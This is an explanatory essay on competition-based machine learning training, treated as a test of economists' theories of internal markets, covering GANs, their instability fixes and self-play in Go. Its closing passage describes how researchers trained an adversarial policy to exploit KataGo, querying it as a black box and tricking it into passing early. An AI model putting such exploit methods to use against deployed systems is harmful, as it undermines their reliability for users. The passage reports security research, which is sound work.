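# Designed competition in machine learning training as a test of internal markets

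## The puzzle of the firm and how a training run can test it

Designed competition is a way of training computer programs by having them compete against each other under rules set by a designer. The designer is the person, team or system that sets the contest's rules, rewards and resources, and can change them. For example, one program forges pictures while another tries to spot the forgeries, or a Go program plays against copies of itself. The technique belongs to machine learning, in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote.

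Competition between independent firms is supposed to keep them efficient and inventive. Since the 1930s, economists have asked why one very large firm could not get the same benefits internally. Competition inside one organisation or AI system, with or without prices, is an internal market. A training run with rival learners is a small, artificial internal market in which one party owns all the contestants and can overrule any of them. How well the rivalry holds up in such a run is partial evidence on the economists' question, and on whether a single AI system could keep useful rivalry going within itself.

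### Why firms exist, and why there is more than one

Economic theory in the 1930s described an economy coordinated by prices. If a kind of labour earns more in one use than in another, workers move to the better-paid use until the difference is gone. Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that inside a company, a workman moves from department Y to department X because a manager tells him to, instead of following prices. If prices coordinate production so well, it is odd that managers direct so much of it.

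Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. One long-term contract saves some of that trouble, but a buyer often cannot say years ahead what he will want. So the contract sets limits on what the supplier must do and lets the buyer decide the details later. Coase was willing to call the arrangement a firm once the buyer directed the work in this way.

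If organising work inside a firm removes costs, why doesn't one big firm produce everything? Coase thought that as a firm grows, each additional transaction costs more to organise, the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put resources, and people may want higher pay than they would at a small firm. A firm therefore grows until one more transaction costs as much inside as outside. This is hard to dispute but doesn't explain much. Jacques Crémer (2010), in *Solving the "Selective Intervention" Puzzle*, remarks that Coase gave very little guidance on how to evaluate these costs and benefits, and that later economists have spent much of their effort on that gap.

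### Williamson's version of the puzzle

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Oliver Williamson (1985) asked why a large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. Suppose that one firm buys another and tells the managers it has acquired to carry on exactly as before, so nothing gets worse. The owner then steps in only where doing so brings a net gain, a policy called selective intervention. Under this policy, the combined firm could never do worse than its parts did separately, and would sometimes do better. Repeating the argument would eventually put the whole economy in one firm. Actual economies have many firms, so some step in the argument must fail.

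The construction rules out several older explanations of what limits a firm's size. Frank Knight argued in 1921 that the limit is how much uncertainty one manager can cope with. But a merger adds no uncertainty to the world, and decisions can stay with whoever made them before. Williamson also gave up his own 1967 theory that firms are limited because messages degrade as they pass through layers of management. Degraded messages limit a firm's size only if everything has to travel to the top and back, and an owner who intervenes selectively doesn't need to run the firm that way.

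Suppose two workshops are worth 10 each on their own, or 20 in all. A common owner who steps in only when it helps, perhaps by combining two half-empty deliveries, adds 3, for a total of 23. Now suppose the workshops' managers expect the owner to meddle and to take part of what they bring in.

Say that a manager chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. The workshop takes in 20*e*, and the effort costs the manager 10*e*² in long hours and worry. An independent manager keeps all the takings, does best at *e* = 1, and runs a workshop worth 20 − 10 = 10. A manager who expects to keep only a share *s* of the takings does best at *e* = *s*, and the value of the workshop falls to

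10 − 10(1 − *s*)².

If both managers expect to keep half, each workshop is worth 7.5, so the pair is worth 15. The owner's useful interventions raise that to 18, which is still less than the 20 the workshops were worth apart. Combining them breaks even when the managers expect to keep about 61 per cent.

In this example, value is lost if the managers do not believe the owner will hold back, even if he never takes a penny. Peter Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, gives a similar summary of Williamson's answer, in which project managers will not believe the promise and will protect their own returns in ways that reduce value. The loss depends on how much the managers expect the owner to take. If they expect to keep nine tenths, the firm loses only 0.2 in total. If common ownership were worth 6 instead of 3, the merger would still be worthwhile even with managers expecting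 to keep half. This fits Williamson's view that firms combine when their units depend on equipment or skills with little value elsewhere, so that the gains from common control are large.

### Why the owner's promise fails

Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), divides the bargain into four promises, none of them enforceable. The owner promises that the acquired unit will keep its net receipts, and the unit's manager promises to take due care of machines that now belong to the owner. The owner also promises to give orders only when he expects a net benefit. Finally, he promises to report that benefit candidly and share it as agreed.

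Before the sale, the manager owned the machines and bore the loss if they wore out early. Afterwards, the manager still gains from high output but has no stake in what the machines will be worth in five years. The manager therefore profits most by running them hard and leaving the maintenance to a successor. The owner can send inspectors, but the two separate firms did not have to pay for inspection.

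The owner can use the accounts in a similar way. He now sets the price at which the unit sells to the rest of the firm and decides how much of the shared costs to charge to it. An independent supplier who disliked the price could take the machines and leave, but a division manager can't, because he no longer owns them. So the owner can let the unit keep all its net earnings, as promised, while reducing those earnings to almost nothing.

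When both sides see this coming, the firm usually relies on salaries and supervision, which Williamson calls low-powered incentives. People on salaries are easier to redirect but have less reason to exert themselves. He thinks the loss is especially severe where innovation matters. An independent supplier that makes a breakthrough will probably refuse a customer who asks for a "fair share" of the profits, but a division of the same firm will probably give a sister division something. Everybody knows this before the research starts.

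The argument is weaker for the many firms already run by salaried managers who own no stake, because buying such a firm takes no ownership away from the people who run it. Williamson saw this and responded that in a bigger firm, promotion tends to go to conciliators, managers trade favours, and a failing unit gets second chances that an outside customer would never give it. He conceded that the effects on salaried managers are more speculative than those on owner-managers and probably weaker, and he called his handful of company histories merely suggestive.

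Some economists are not persuaded that he identified the right cause. Nicolai Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, objects that the two main mechanisms, neglected machines and doctored accounts, show that merging is costly because it blunts incentives, but do not directly show that intervening is costly. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, notes that Kenneth Arrow looked for the explanation in the structure of information inside firms. Klein himself prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation, which holds that planners without real market prices cannot work out what their resources are worth.

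Formal models written since 1985 have made the core of the idea clearer. In older contract theory, the owner writes a contract and then does nothing more. Crémer argues that in every successful solution to the puzzle, the owner keeps acting after the contract is signed and cannot commit to acting as though the merger had never happened. This can cause trouble even if the owner isn't greedy. In a model that Crémer published in 1995, an owner with inside information can see that a manager is capable even when results are bad, so the manager has less reason to work hard for good results than he would under an outsider who saw only the results.

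This last point matters for machine learning, where the designer usually has nothing to gain by cheating the learners. Even a well-meaning designer can rescue a loser or change the rules halfway through.

### What happens in a training run

Companies have long tried to create internal markets. In *Bringing the Market Inside the Firm?*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) discuss economists' proposals from the 1950s and 1960s that divisions charge each other market prices. Company experience is hard to use as evidence because nobody can run the same company twice, once with a merger and once without. Designers can restart a training run from the same point, change one rule and compare the results. Learners may not resemble managers closely enough for a fair comparison, but the experiment can be repeated.

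A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a board position or a sentence, into an output. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Training means changing the parameters to improve some score. In a contest, the score is often a *reward*, a number that the rules assign to an outcome, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The reward only affects how the parameters change next. Unlike a worker who earns a wage, the model does not keep or spend it.

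The usual way to change them is the *gradient step*. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the score would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters a short distance uphill:

θ_new = θ + η∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the score, ∇J for the gradient and η for a small number that sets the step length. When the score measures error, the step goes downhill instead. A long training run may repeat this step millions of times.

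A *policy* is a learner's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play rock" is a policy, and so is "play each with probability one third". A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent, so the best response to always-rock is always-paper. A *zero-sum game* is one in which one side's gain equals the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum if a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

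A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both sides to play each move at random a third of the time. An opponent can exploit any other policy. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If one side plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, always playing paper earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average. Against the even mixture, every policy averages zero. More generally, an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. Equilibrium policies carry no such guarantee in games that are not zero-sum, and both players in those games may do better by competing less hard.

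Competing learners may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists. If two learners play rock-paper-scissors and take turns switching to the best response to the other's last move, one answers rock with paper, the other answers paper with scissors, and the first answers scissors with rock. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponent, but after three switches the play is back at rock. This happens because each learner's switch changes which move is best for the other, whereas a single learner on a fixed task has a goal that stays the same.

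### Four questions for any designed contest

In a training run, the designer roughly corresponds to the owner in the economists' story, the learners to the divisions, and the reward, in part, to net receipts. Four questions help determine whether the contest produces productive rivalry, meaning competition that keeps improving the rivals by a measure taken outside the contest, and how much help it needed.

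1. Did the rivals keep improving by an outside measure? Results inside the contest cannot settle it. Two evenly matched players each win about half their decisive games whether both are beginners or both are masters. Somebody has to test them on something else, such as opponents who took no part in the training.

2. Did variety survive? Part of the value of a market is that many firms try different things at once, and some of the odd ones turn out to be right. Learners with the same designer and the same reward may all settle on one way of doing the task.

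3. Did they stay opposed? Rivals with a common owner may find that both can score well by not competing very hard. A strictly zero-sum reward leaves nothing for them to share, though a designer who wants something more complicated than a winner often can't use one.

4. What did the designer have to supply or change? This is the closest counterpart to selective intervention. It covers what the designer provides at the start, such as real data or an automatic referee, as well as repairs made along the way. A contest that runs by itself under fixed rules is much stronger evidence for internal markets than one that engineers had to rescue every few days. Published results tend to describe the version that worked, so it is easy to underestimate how many rescues there were.

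## Generative adversarial networks: a forger and a detective trained together

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of models that train against each other until one can produce convincing imitations of real data, usually pictures. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design and compared it to counterfeiters passing fake banknotes while the police try to spot them, with both teams improving until nobody can tell the fakes from real notes. Researchers have spent more than ten years fixing problems with GANs, which has left a good record of what goes wrong when two models simply compete.

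### How the contest works

The forger is the *generator*, a neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic). It takes a list of random numbers *z* and turns it into a picture *G*(*z*), so different random numbers should give different pictures. The detective is the *discriminator*, a second network. It takes a picture *x* and outputs *D*(*x*), an estimate of the probability that *x* came from the real collection. Training repeats three steps:

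1. The training program draws some real pictures, and some lists of random numbers that the generator turns into fakes.
2. The discriminator's parameters move one gradient step towards high probabilities for the real pictures and low ones for the fakes.
3. The generator turns new random numbers into new fakes, and its parameters move one step towards fakes that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

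In this original design, the generator learns only from the gradient passed back through the discriminator, without receiving any real pictures. The gradient describes how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel in a generated picture were slightly brighter or darker.

In symbols, the two networks play

min over *G*, max over *D*: V = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

where E means an average, over real pictures in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so a confident mistake costs the discriminator a lot. A discriminator that gives a real picture 0.9 and a fake 0.2 scores log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33. One that answers 0.5 every time scores −1.39. The generator has no influence on the first term, and it lowers V by making fakes that the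 discriminator rates more highly. The game is zero-sum.

Against a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

*D**(*x*) = p_data(*x*) / (p_data(*x*) + p_g(*x*))

where p_data and p_g give how common the picture *x* is among the real pictures and among the fakes. If some kind of picture turns up three times as often among the real ones, the right answer is 3/4. Goodfellow and colleagues put this discriminator back into V and showed that the result is −log 4 plus a term measuring how far apart the two distributions are. That term is zero only when they match exactly. So the generator does best by reproducing the real data, variety included, and at that point the discriminator can do no better than answer 1/2 to everything. The data fix the end point of this rivalry in advance, which makes it quite unlike a market where firms might come up with something new.

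The proof that training converges assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response every time and that training adjusts the probability of each picture directly. Real training adjusts parameters, each of which affects many pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues admitted that they had no guarantee for this case and relied on neural networks usually working well in practice.

Goodfellow and colleagues also had to change the generator's objective. Early in training, the fakes are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and log(1 − *D*) is then almost flat. Suppose *D* is 0.01 for some fake. If the discriminator uses the usual logistic function to turn a score into a probability, the slope of log(1 − *D*) with respect to that score has size 0.01, while the slope of log *D* is 0.99. They therefore trained the generator to raise log *D* instead, which keeps the same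 equilibrium and, in this example, makes the gradient about a hundred times larger. The rewards no longer sum to zero, but the two networks still push every fake's score in opposite directions.

### Rivals that circle each other

Even with a good push, the two networks may never settle. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains this with a game in which each player controls one number. One player picks *x* and wants the product *xy* to be small, and the other picks *y* and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. The slope of *xy* in the *x* direction is *y*, and in the *y* direction it is *x*, so simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 give

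x_new = x − 0.1y
y_new = y + 0.1x

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = 1.01(x² + y²)

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2). After 63 steps they have circled the origin about once and are 1.37 times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps only slow the outward drift. With steps of 0.01 the factor is 1.0001, and with infinitely small steps the players circle forever at the same distance. Each player keeps undoing the other's progress, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle.

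*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes a GAN whose generator and discriminator have one parameter each. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator puts all its output at some other point, and the discriminator is a straight line through 0 that can tilt either way. If the generator's output is to the right of 0, the line tilts so that points further left score higher, and the output moves left. The line keeps getting steeper until the output reaches 0, so the output moves past 0, and the same thing happens in reverse on the other side.

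Near equilibrium this is the *xy* game again, up to a constant. If the players move simultaneously, they drift outward at any step size. When the players took turns, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles and no sign of convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that GANs converge near equilibrium if the data fill the space of possibilities. Photographs occupy only a thin slice of that space, since almost every arrangement of pixels is noise, and Mescheder and colleagues argue that the cycling can arise whenever the data are confined in this way.

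Their remedy is to charge the discriminator for tilting. In the *xy* game, subtract (γ/2)*y*² from the score of the player who controls *y*, where γ sets how heavy the charge is. That player's step becomes

y_new = y + 0.1x − 0.1γy

With γ = 1, the squared distance now shrinks by 9 per cent a step on average, and the players spiral in. The player who controls *x* follows the same rule as before, so penalising one player is enough to make both converge, at least in this game. For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that similar penalties give convergence from starting points close to equilibrium, but their proof doesn't establish what happens early in training.

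### Collapse onto a few kinds of picture

Real data usually fall into clusters, or modes, such as the ten digits in a collection of handwriting. In *mode collapse*, a learner narrows to a few kinds of output when many were wanted. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse is rare in GANs but partial collapse is common, as when a generator keeps producing different views of the same dog.

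The generator's training objective favors repetition. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) proves that against a fixed discriminator, the best generator maps every random input to the single picture the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. Variety helps the generator only because the discriminator will react to repetition, and an ordinary gradient step doesn't account for that reaction.

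Suppose, for example, that the real data form two clusters on a line, at 10 and 20, and all the fakes start near 0. The discriminator can separate real from fake with one boundary at 5. The fakes then move right until they are just past it, and they end up bunched near 10. Nothing pulls any of them on to 20. When the discriminator learns to give lower scores to everything around 10, the whole bunch can move to 20, and later it can move back.

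*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) shows this happening with data in eight clusters arranged in a ring. The standard generator only ever covered one cluster at a time, moving around the ring to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject its output. Each move helped the generator fool the discriminator but brought it no closer to covering all eight clusters.

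The fix was to calculate, before each generator update, how the discriminator would change over the next *K* steps, and then score the generator against that future discriminator. This adds a term to the gradient for how the discriminator's response depends on what the generator does now. The generator then has less incentive to bunch its outputs together, because its score reflects how the discriminator would respond. With ten steps of lookahead, the generator soon spread over all eight clusters.

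Metz and colleagues also tried a collection with 1,000 kinds of picture, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 31 kinds without lookahead and 327 with ten steps. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, the average rose from 628 to 817 with ten steps, but fell to 524 with a single step. Metz and colleagues deliberately used small networks, and noted that networks of a reasonable size produced all 1,000 kinds without lookahead. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each generator update requires simulating part of the discriminator's training.

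This is almost the reverse of Williamson's problem, in which managers lower their effort because they foresee what the owner will do. The standard GAN's output loses variety because neither network's updates take into account how the other will respond.

### R3GAN: a paired loss and two penalties

By the early 2020s, GANs needed a long list of tricks to work, and few people could explain them. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) set out to replace these tricks with a more stable contest between the two networks. They called the resulting model R3GAN.

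The first change is to the loss, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Let *s*(*x*) be the discriminator's score for a picture before it becomes a probability, with a higher score meaning more real, and let *f*(*t*) = −log(1 + e^(−*t*)), which rises towards 0 as *t* grows. The classic game is then

E[*f*(*s*(*x*))] + E[*f*(−*s*(*G*(*z*)))]

and the paired one, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, is

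E[*f*(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*G*(*z*)))]

The discriminator raises this quantity and the generator lowers it. The classic version compares every fake with the same fixed bar, while the paired version compares each fake with a particular real picture. For example, a fake that scores 3 clears a fixed bar at 0 but trails a real picture that scores 6, so in the paired version the generator can still gain by improving it. Huang and colleagues describe this as keeping a boundary near every real picture instead of one boundary for all of them. They cite a proof by Sun and colleagues that the classic loss has exponentially many points where training can get stuck with some modes dropped, and that the paired loss has none.

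A landscape without dead ends does not guarantee that gradient steps will cross it. Huang and colleagues applied the paired loss to Mescheder's one-parameter GAN and got the same endless circling. So they added two penalties on the discriminator:

R₁ = (γ/2) E over real pictures of ‖∇ₓ*D*‖²
R₂ = (γ/2) E over generated pictures of ‖∇ₓ*D*‖²

The gradient ∇ₓ*D* is taken with respect to the picture's pixels and measures how sharply the detective's verdict changes when the picture changes a little. R₁ penalizes large gradients on real pictures, and R₂ penalizes them on fakes.

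To test the pieces separately, they trained a small network on Stacked MNIST, a collection with 1,000 equally common combinations of three handwritten digits. They used a classifier trained beforehand to count how many combinations the generator could produce, which gives a measure from outside the contest. The last column shows the KL divergence, which is 0 if the generator makes every combination equally often.

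| Loss | Penalties | Combinations covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Real and generated | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Classic | Real and generated | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired | Real only | Training diverged | – |
| Classic | Real only | Training diverged | – |

The two penalties together made training stable, but only the paired loss restored the missing variety. In theory, one penalty should be enough near equilibrium, but a new generator is far from equilibrium. Huang and colleagues found that the discriminator's gradient on the fakes exploded in the failed runs, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the paired loss from failing. The result is less general than the table might suggest, because StyleGAN2, a well-known generator of faces, trains successfully with the classic loss and only the penalty on real pictures.

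For real photographs, Huang and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics that a separate image classifier extracts from real and generated pictures. A lower score is better. On faces, removing the tricks from StyleGAN2 worsened its FID from 7.5 to 12.5. The new loss recovered less than one point of that increase, and a more modern network brought the FID down to 7.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from the network, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to change the network. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

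### Beside diffusion models

Diffusion models have become the usual way to generate pictures. They are trained without a rival network, and they make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it, often over dozens or hundreds of passes through a network. A GAN needs only one pass. On small photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, R3GAN scored 2.09, better than the 2.23 of a strong diffusion model that takes 79 passes. It did slightly worse on recall, which measures how much of the real variety a model covers, scoring 0.59 against about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues had not tested it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating pictures from text.

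*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) combined R3GAN's paired loss and an approximate form of its two penalties with the transformer, the type of network that most large AI models use. On ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, its model reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass (lower is better), while the recent diffusion models in its comparison scored between 2.27 and 1.35 with 250 steps each. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) mixed adversarial training with a method related to diffusion and got 1.94 in one pass from a 112-layer network. Adversarial training is therefore competitive when speed matters, but the best slow models in these comparisons still score better.

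FID needs care as an outside measure because it relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet. If a designer builds the discriminator from such a classifier, the FID improves, but people do not find the pictures any better. Huang and colleagues list those models separately for this reason. Hyun and colleagues flag the same problem in a competitor, although their own discriminator also learns to match the features of a pretrained vision model.

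In text-to-image systems, adversarial training mostly has a supporting role. Developers *distil* a finished diffusion model, which means training a faster model to do the same job in a few passes, and add a discriminator to sharpen the results. *SD3.5-Flash* (2025) works this way, using pictures made by the slower model as its "real" examples. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) distils with an adversarial loss alone. Its one-pass version of SDXL had an FID of 11.03, better than the many-pass original. But the generator starts adversarial training with the original's parameters, which already encode a great deal about pictures.

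### What the designer supplied

The designer's most important contribution to a GAN is the real data. Without real pictures in the classic objective, the discriminator could score perfectly by answering 0 (fake) every time, and the generator would learn nothing about what a face looks like. A GAN is therefore more like a company division whose work the owner keeps comparing with an outside product than like a market that runs on its own.

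The designer also holds back the discriminator, and researchers have disagreed about whether this is wise. Metz and colleagues warned that when one network gets much stronger, the other's learning signal becomes useless. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argued instead that the discriminator should be as accurate as possible, and that if the generator's gradient vanishes, the designer should change the objective rather than weaken the discriminator. The penalties in R3GAN are something of a compromise, since they limit how steeply the discriminator's output changes without directly penalizing correct classifications.

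Sometimes the designer has to intervene during training, though the interventions can be scheduled in advance. Li and colleagues' discriminator receives each picture as a random mixture of features from a frozen vision model. Designers normally draw this mixture once and keep it. With a fixed mixture, picture quality improved quickly, then fluctuated and slowly declined. When Li and colleagues gave the trained discriminator a new mixture, the gap between its scores for real and generated pictures fell from about 5 to about 0, so it could tell them apart only with the mixture it had trained on. Generated pictures were also harder to detect through that mixture than through a new one, which suggests that the generator had adapted to it too. Redrawing the mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. *SD3.5-Flash* similarly resets part of the discriminator at intervals.

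The settings do not carry over easily from one network or dataset to another either. Hyun and colleagues found that larger GANs often diverged under settings that worked for smaller ones, and they had to lower the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Scarcity*, trained R3GAN on about 3,600 images of human embryos. They began with a penalty schedule modelled on one that had worked for tens of thousands of faces, lowering γ from 150 to 15. The discriminator overwhelmed the generator, and the FID stayed around 259. After a long series of experiments, they reversed the schedule, raising γ from 5 to 40, and trained for longer, which brought the FID down to 36.

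## Self-play in Go: superhuman strength with a hole in it

The two networks in a GAN do different jobs, and one can easily overpower the other. Self-play avoids that problem by training a learner against current or past copies of itself, so the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. In the board game Go, the rules determine the winner, so the designer doesn't need to supply outside data such as real pictures. Programs trained this way went from random moves to beating the best earlier programs within days, which makes Go the strongest case for designed competition. Yet in 2022, researchers trained a program that beat one of the strongest self-play programs almost every time, even though it loses to human amateurs.

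### How AlphaGo Zero trained

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the game without human examples. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. The first, *p*, gives a probability to each possible move. The second, *v*, forecasts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

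1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move, a search tries out 1,600 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions, or that it has rarely tried. The share of tries that each move receives gives a second and usually better set of probabilities, π.
2. At the end of a game, the program applies the rules and records the result *z* as 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
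3. Gradient steps on positions from recent games reduce the error (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term grows when the forecast was wrong, and the second grows when the network's quick guesses differ from the search's choices.
4. After every 1,000 gradient steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

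Looking ahead usually improves on the network's quick guesses, so the network has better moves to imitate. Each improvement in the network then makes the next search stronger.

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, without human intervention. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days and won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited the gain to the program not being limited by human knowledge, and one comparison supports them. A network trained on human games predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

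In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then removed the fourth step. Their program, AlphaZero, continually updated a single network and always played the latest version against itself. It beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The method also worked for chess, where AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against the champion program Stockfish.

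So the designer had much less to do than in a GAN, but still supplied more than the rules. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings in a preliminary run and added randomness to its training games. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random in proportion to how often the search had tried them. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search. Without some randomness, two identical players would tend to repeat the same few games.

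### When beating the last opponent counts as progress

The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was stronger than any human was indirect. It beat Master, which had beaten the human players. Training relied on a similar chain, in which each version beat the one before. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the player at the end of such a chain can still lose to the one at the start.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) identifies the assumptions behind self-play. Its theory gives each pair of players a payoff φ(*v*, *w*), which is positive when *v* tends to beat *w*. One possible payoff is *v*'s probability of winning minus one half, so if *v* wins 70 per cent of the time, φ(*v*, *w*) = 0.2 and φ(*w*, *v*) = −0.2. Swapping the players always flips the sign. The theory doesn't cover GANs, because a generator and a discriminator can't swap places.

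A game is *transitive* if every player has a rating *f* and the payoff is the difference between ratings:

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

Here, whatever improves a player against one opponent improves it against all of them, so in principle any opponent would do for training. In practice the opponent's strength matters, because wins and losses stop being informative when the match is lopsided. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use for ratings, sets the probability of winning at

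P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))))

where α sets the scale. The slope of P with respect to a player's own rating is αP(1 − P). That is 0.25α in an even match and 0.0099α for a player who already wins 99 per cent of the time, so the push to improve is about 25 times weaker. Self-play keeps every match close to even, where the slope is largest.

A game is *cyclic* if every player's payoff averages zero over all possible opponents, so that losses to some opponents cancel wins against others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive game, the payoff for each pair is the difference between their ratings, where a player's rating is its average payoff against everyone. Subtracting this difference from the pair's original payoff leaves the cyclic game, in which every player's payoff averages zero.

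For example, suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and A and C are even. The payoffs, which are win rates minus one half, are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Each player's rating is its average payoff against all three players, counting each player as tied with itself, so A is rated 0.1, B 0 and C −0.1. The differences between ratings give predicted payoffs of 0.1 for A against B, 0.1 for B against C and 0.2 for A against C. Subtracting these from the actual payoffs leaves 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. In this remainder, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors. The ratings also depend on who is in the pool, so a strategy that nobody in the pool plays has no effect on them.

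### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the purely cyclic case with a game whose players are points on a disc. It is simplest on the rim of a disc of radius 1, where the payoff is

φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

This is the sine of the angle from *v* anticlockwise to *w*. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is 90 degrees, so the best response to any player is the point 90 degrees clockwise from it.

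If the rim is a clock face and the first player is at twelve o'clock, the best response is at three o'clock. The next best responses are at six, nine and then twelve again, so four improvements lead back to the original player. Each new player beats the previous one by the maximum margin. But the six o'clock player only ties with the original, because the sine of 180 degrees is 0, and the nine o'clock player, after three improvements, loses to the original by the maximum margin. A designer who compared each version only with the previous one would see a maximum win at every step and mistake it for progress.

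Most games have both parts. Suppose each player also has a skill level, the payoff is the sine plus the difference in skill, and each round of training adds 0.1 to skill. After four rounds, the player is back at twelve o'clock and beats its original version by 0.4. But after three rounds, its payoff against the original is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. A player's skill can therefore rise steadily while it still loses to some less skilled opponents.

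Researchers had reason to think that this wouldn't affect a very strong Go program. AlphaGo Zero's training progressed smoothly, without the oscillations its developers expected from earlier work. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggested that real games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at its upper end, so cycles should become rarer among the best players. *JiangJun* (2023) found this pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most cycling at middle ratings, although records of ordinary games contain only the strategies that people ordinarily play.

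### A weak program that beats a strong one

An *exploiter* is a learner trained to find another learner's weaknesses rather than to beat all opponents. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained exploiters against their own copy of AlphaZero. In Go, the exploiter won by steering games towards final positions that AlphaZero scored wrongly. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, so the result looked like a technicality. In chess, an exploiter beat an early version of the program but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspected that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, which leaves open whether those versions had a weakness.

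In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trains by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. The attackers could run its network on any position but could not see its parameters.

Wang and colleagues started their exploiter with random parameters and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the exploiter. The exploiter would have learned little from losing every game, so its first opponent was an old, weak version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search further ahead.

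The first exploiter took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This was another scoring problem, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program.

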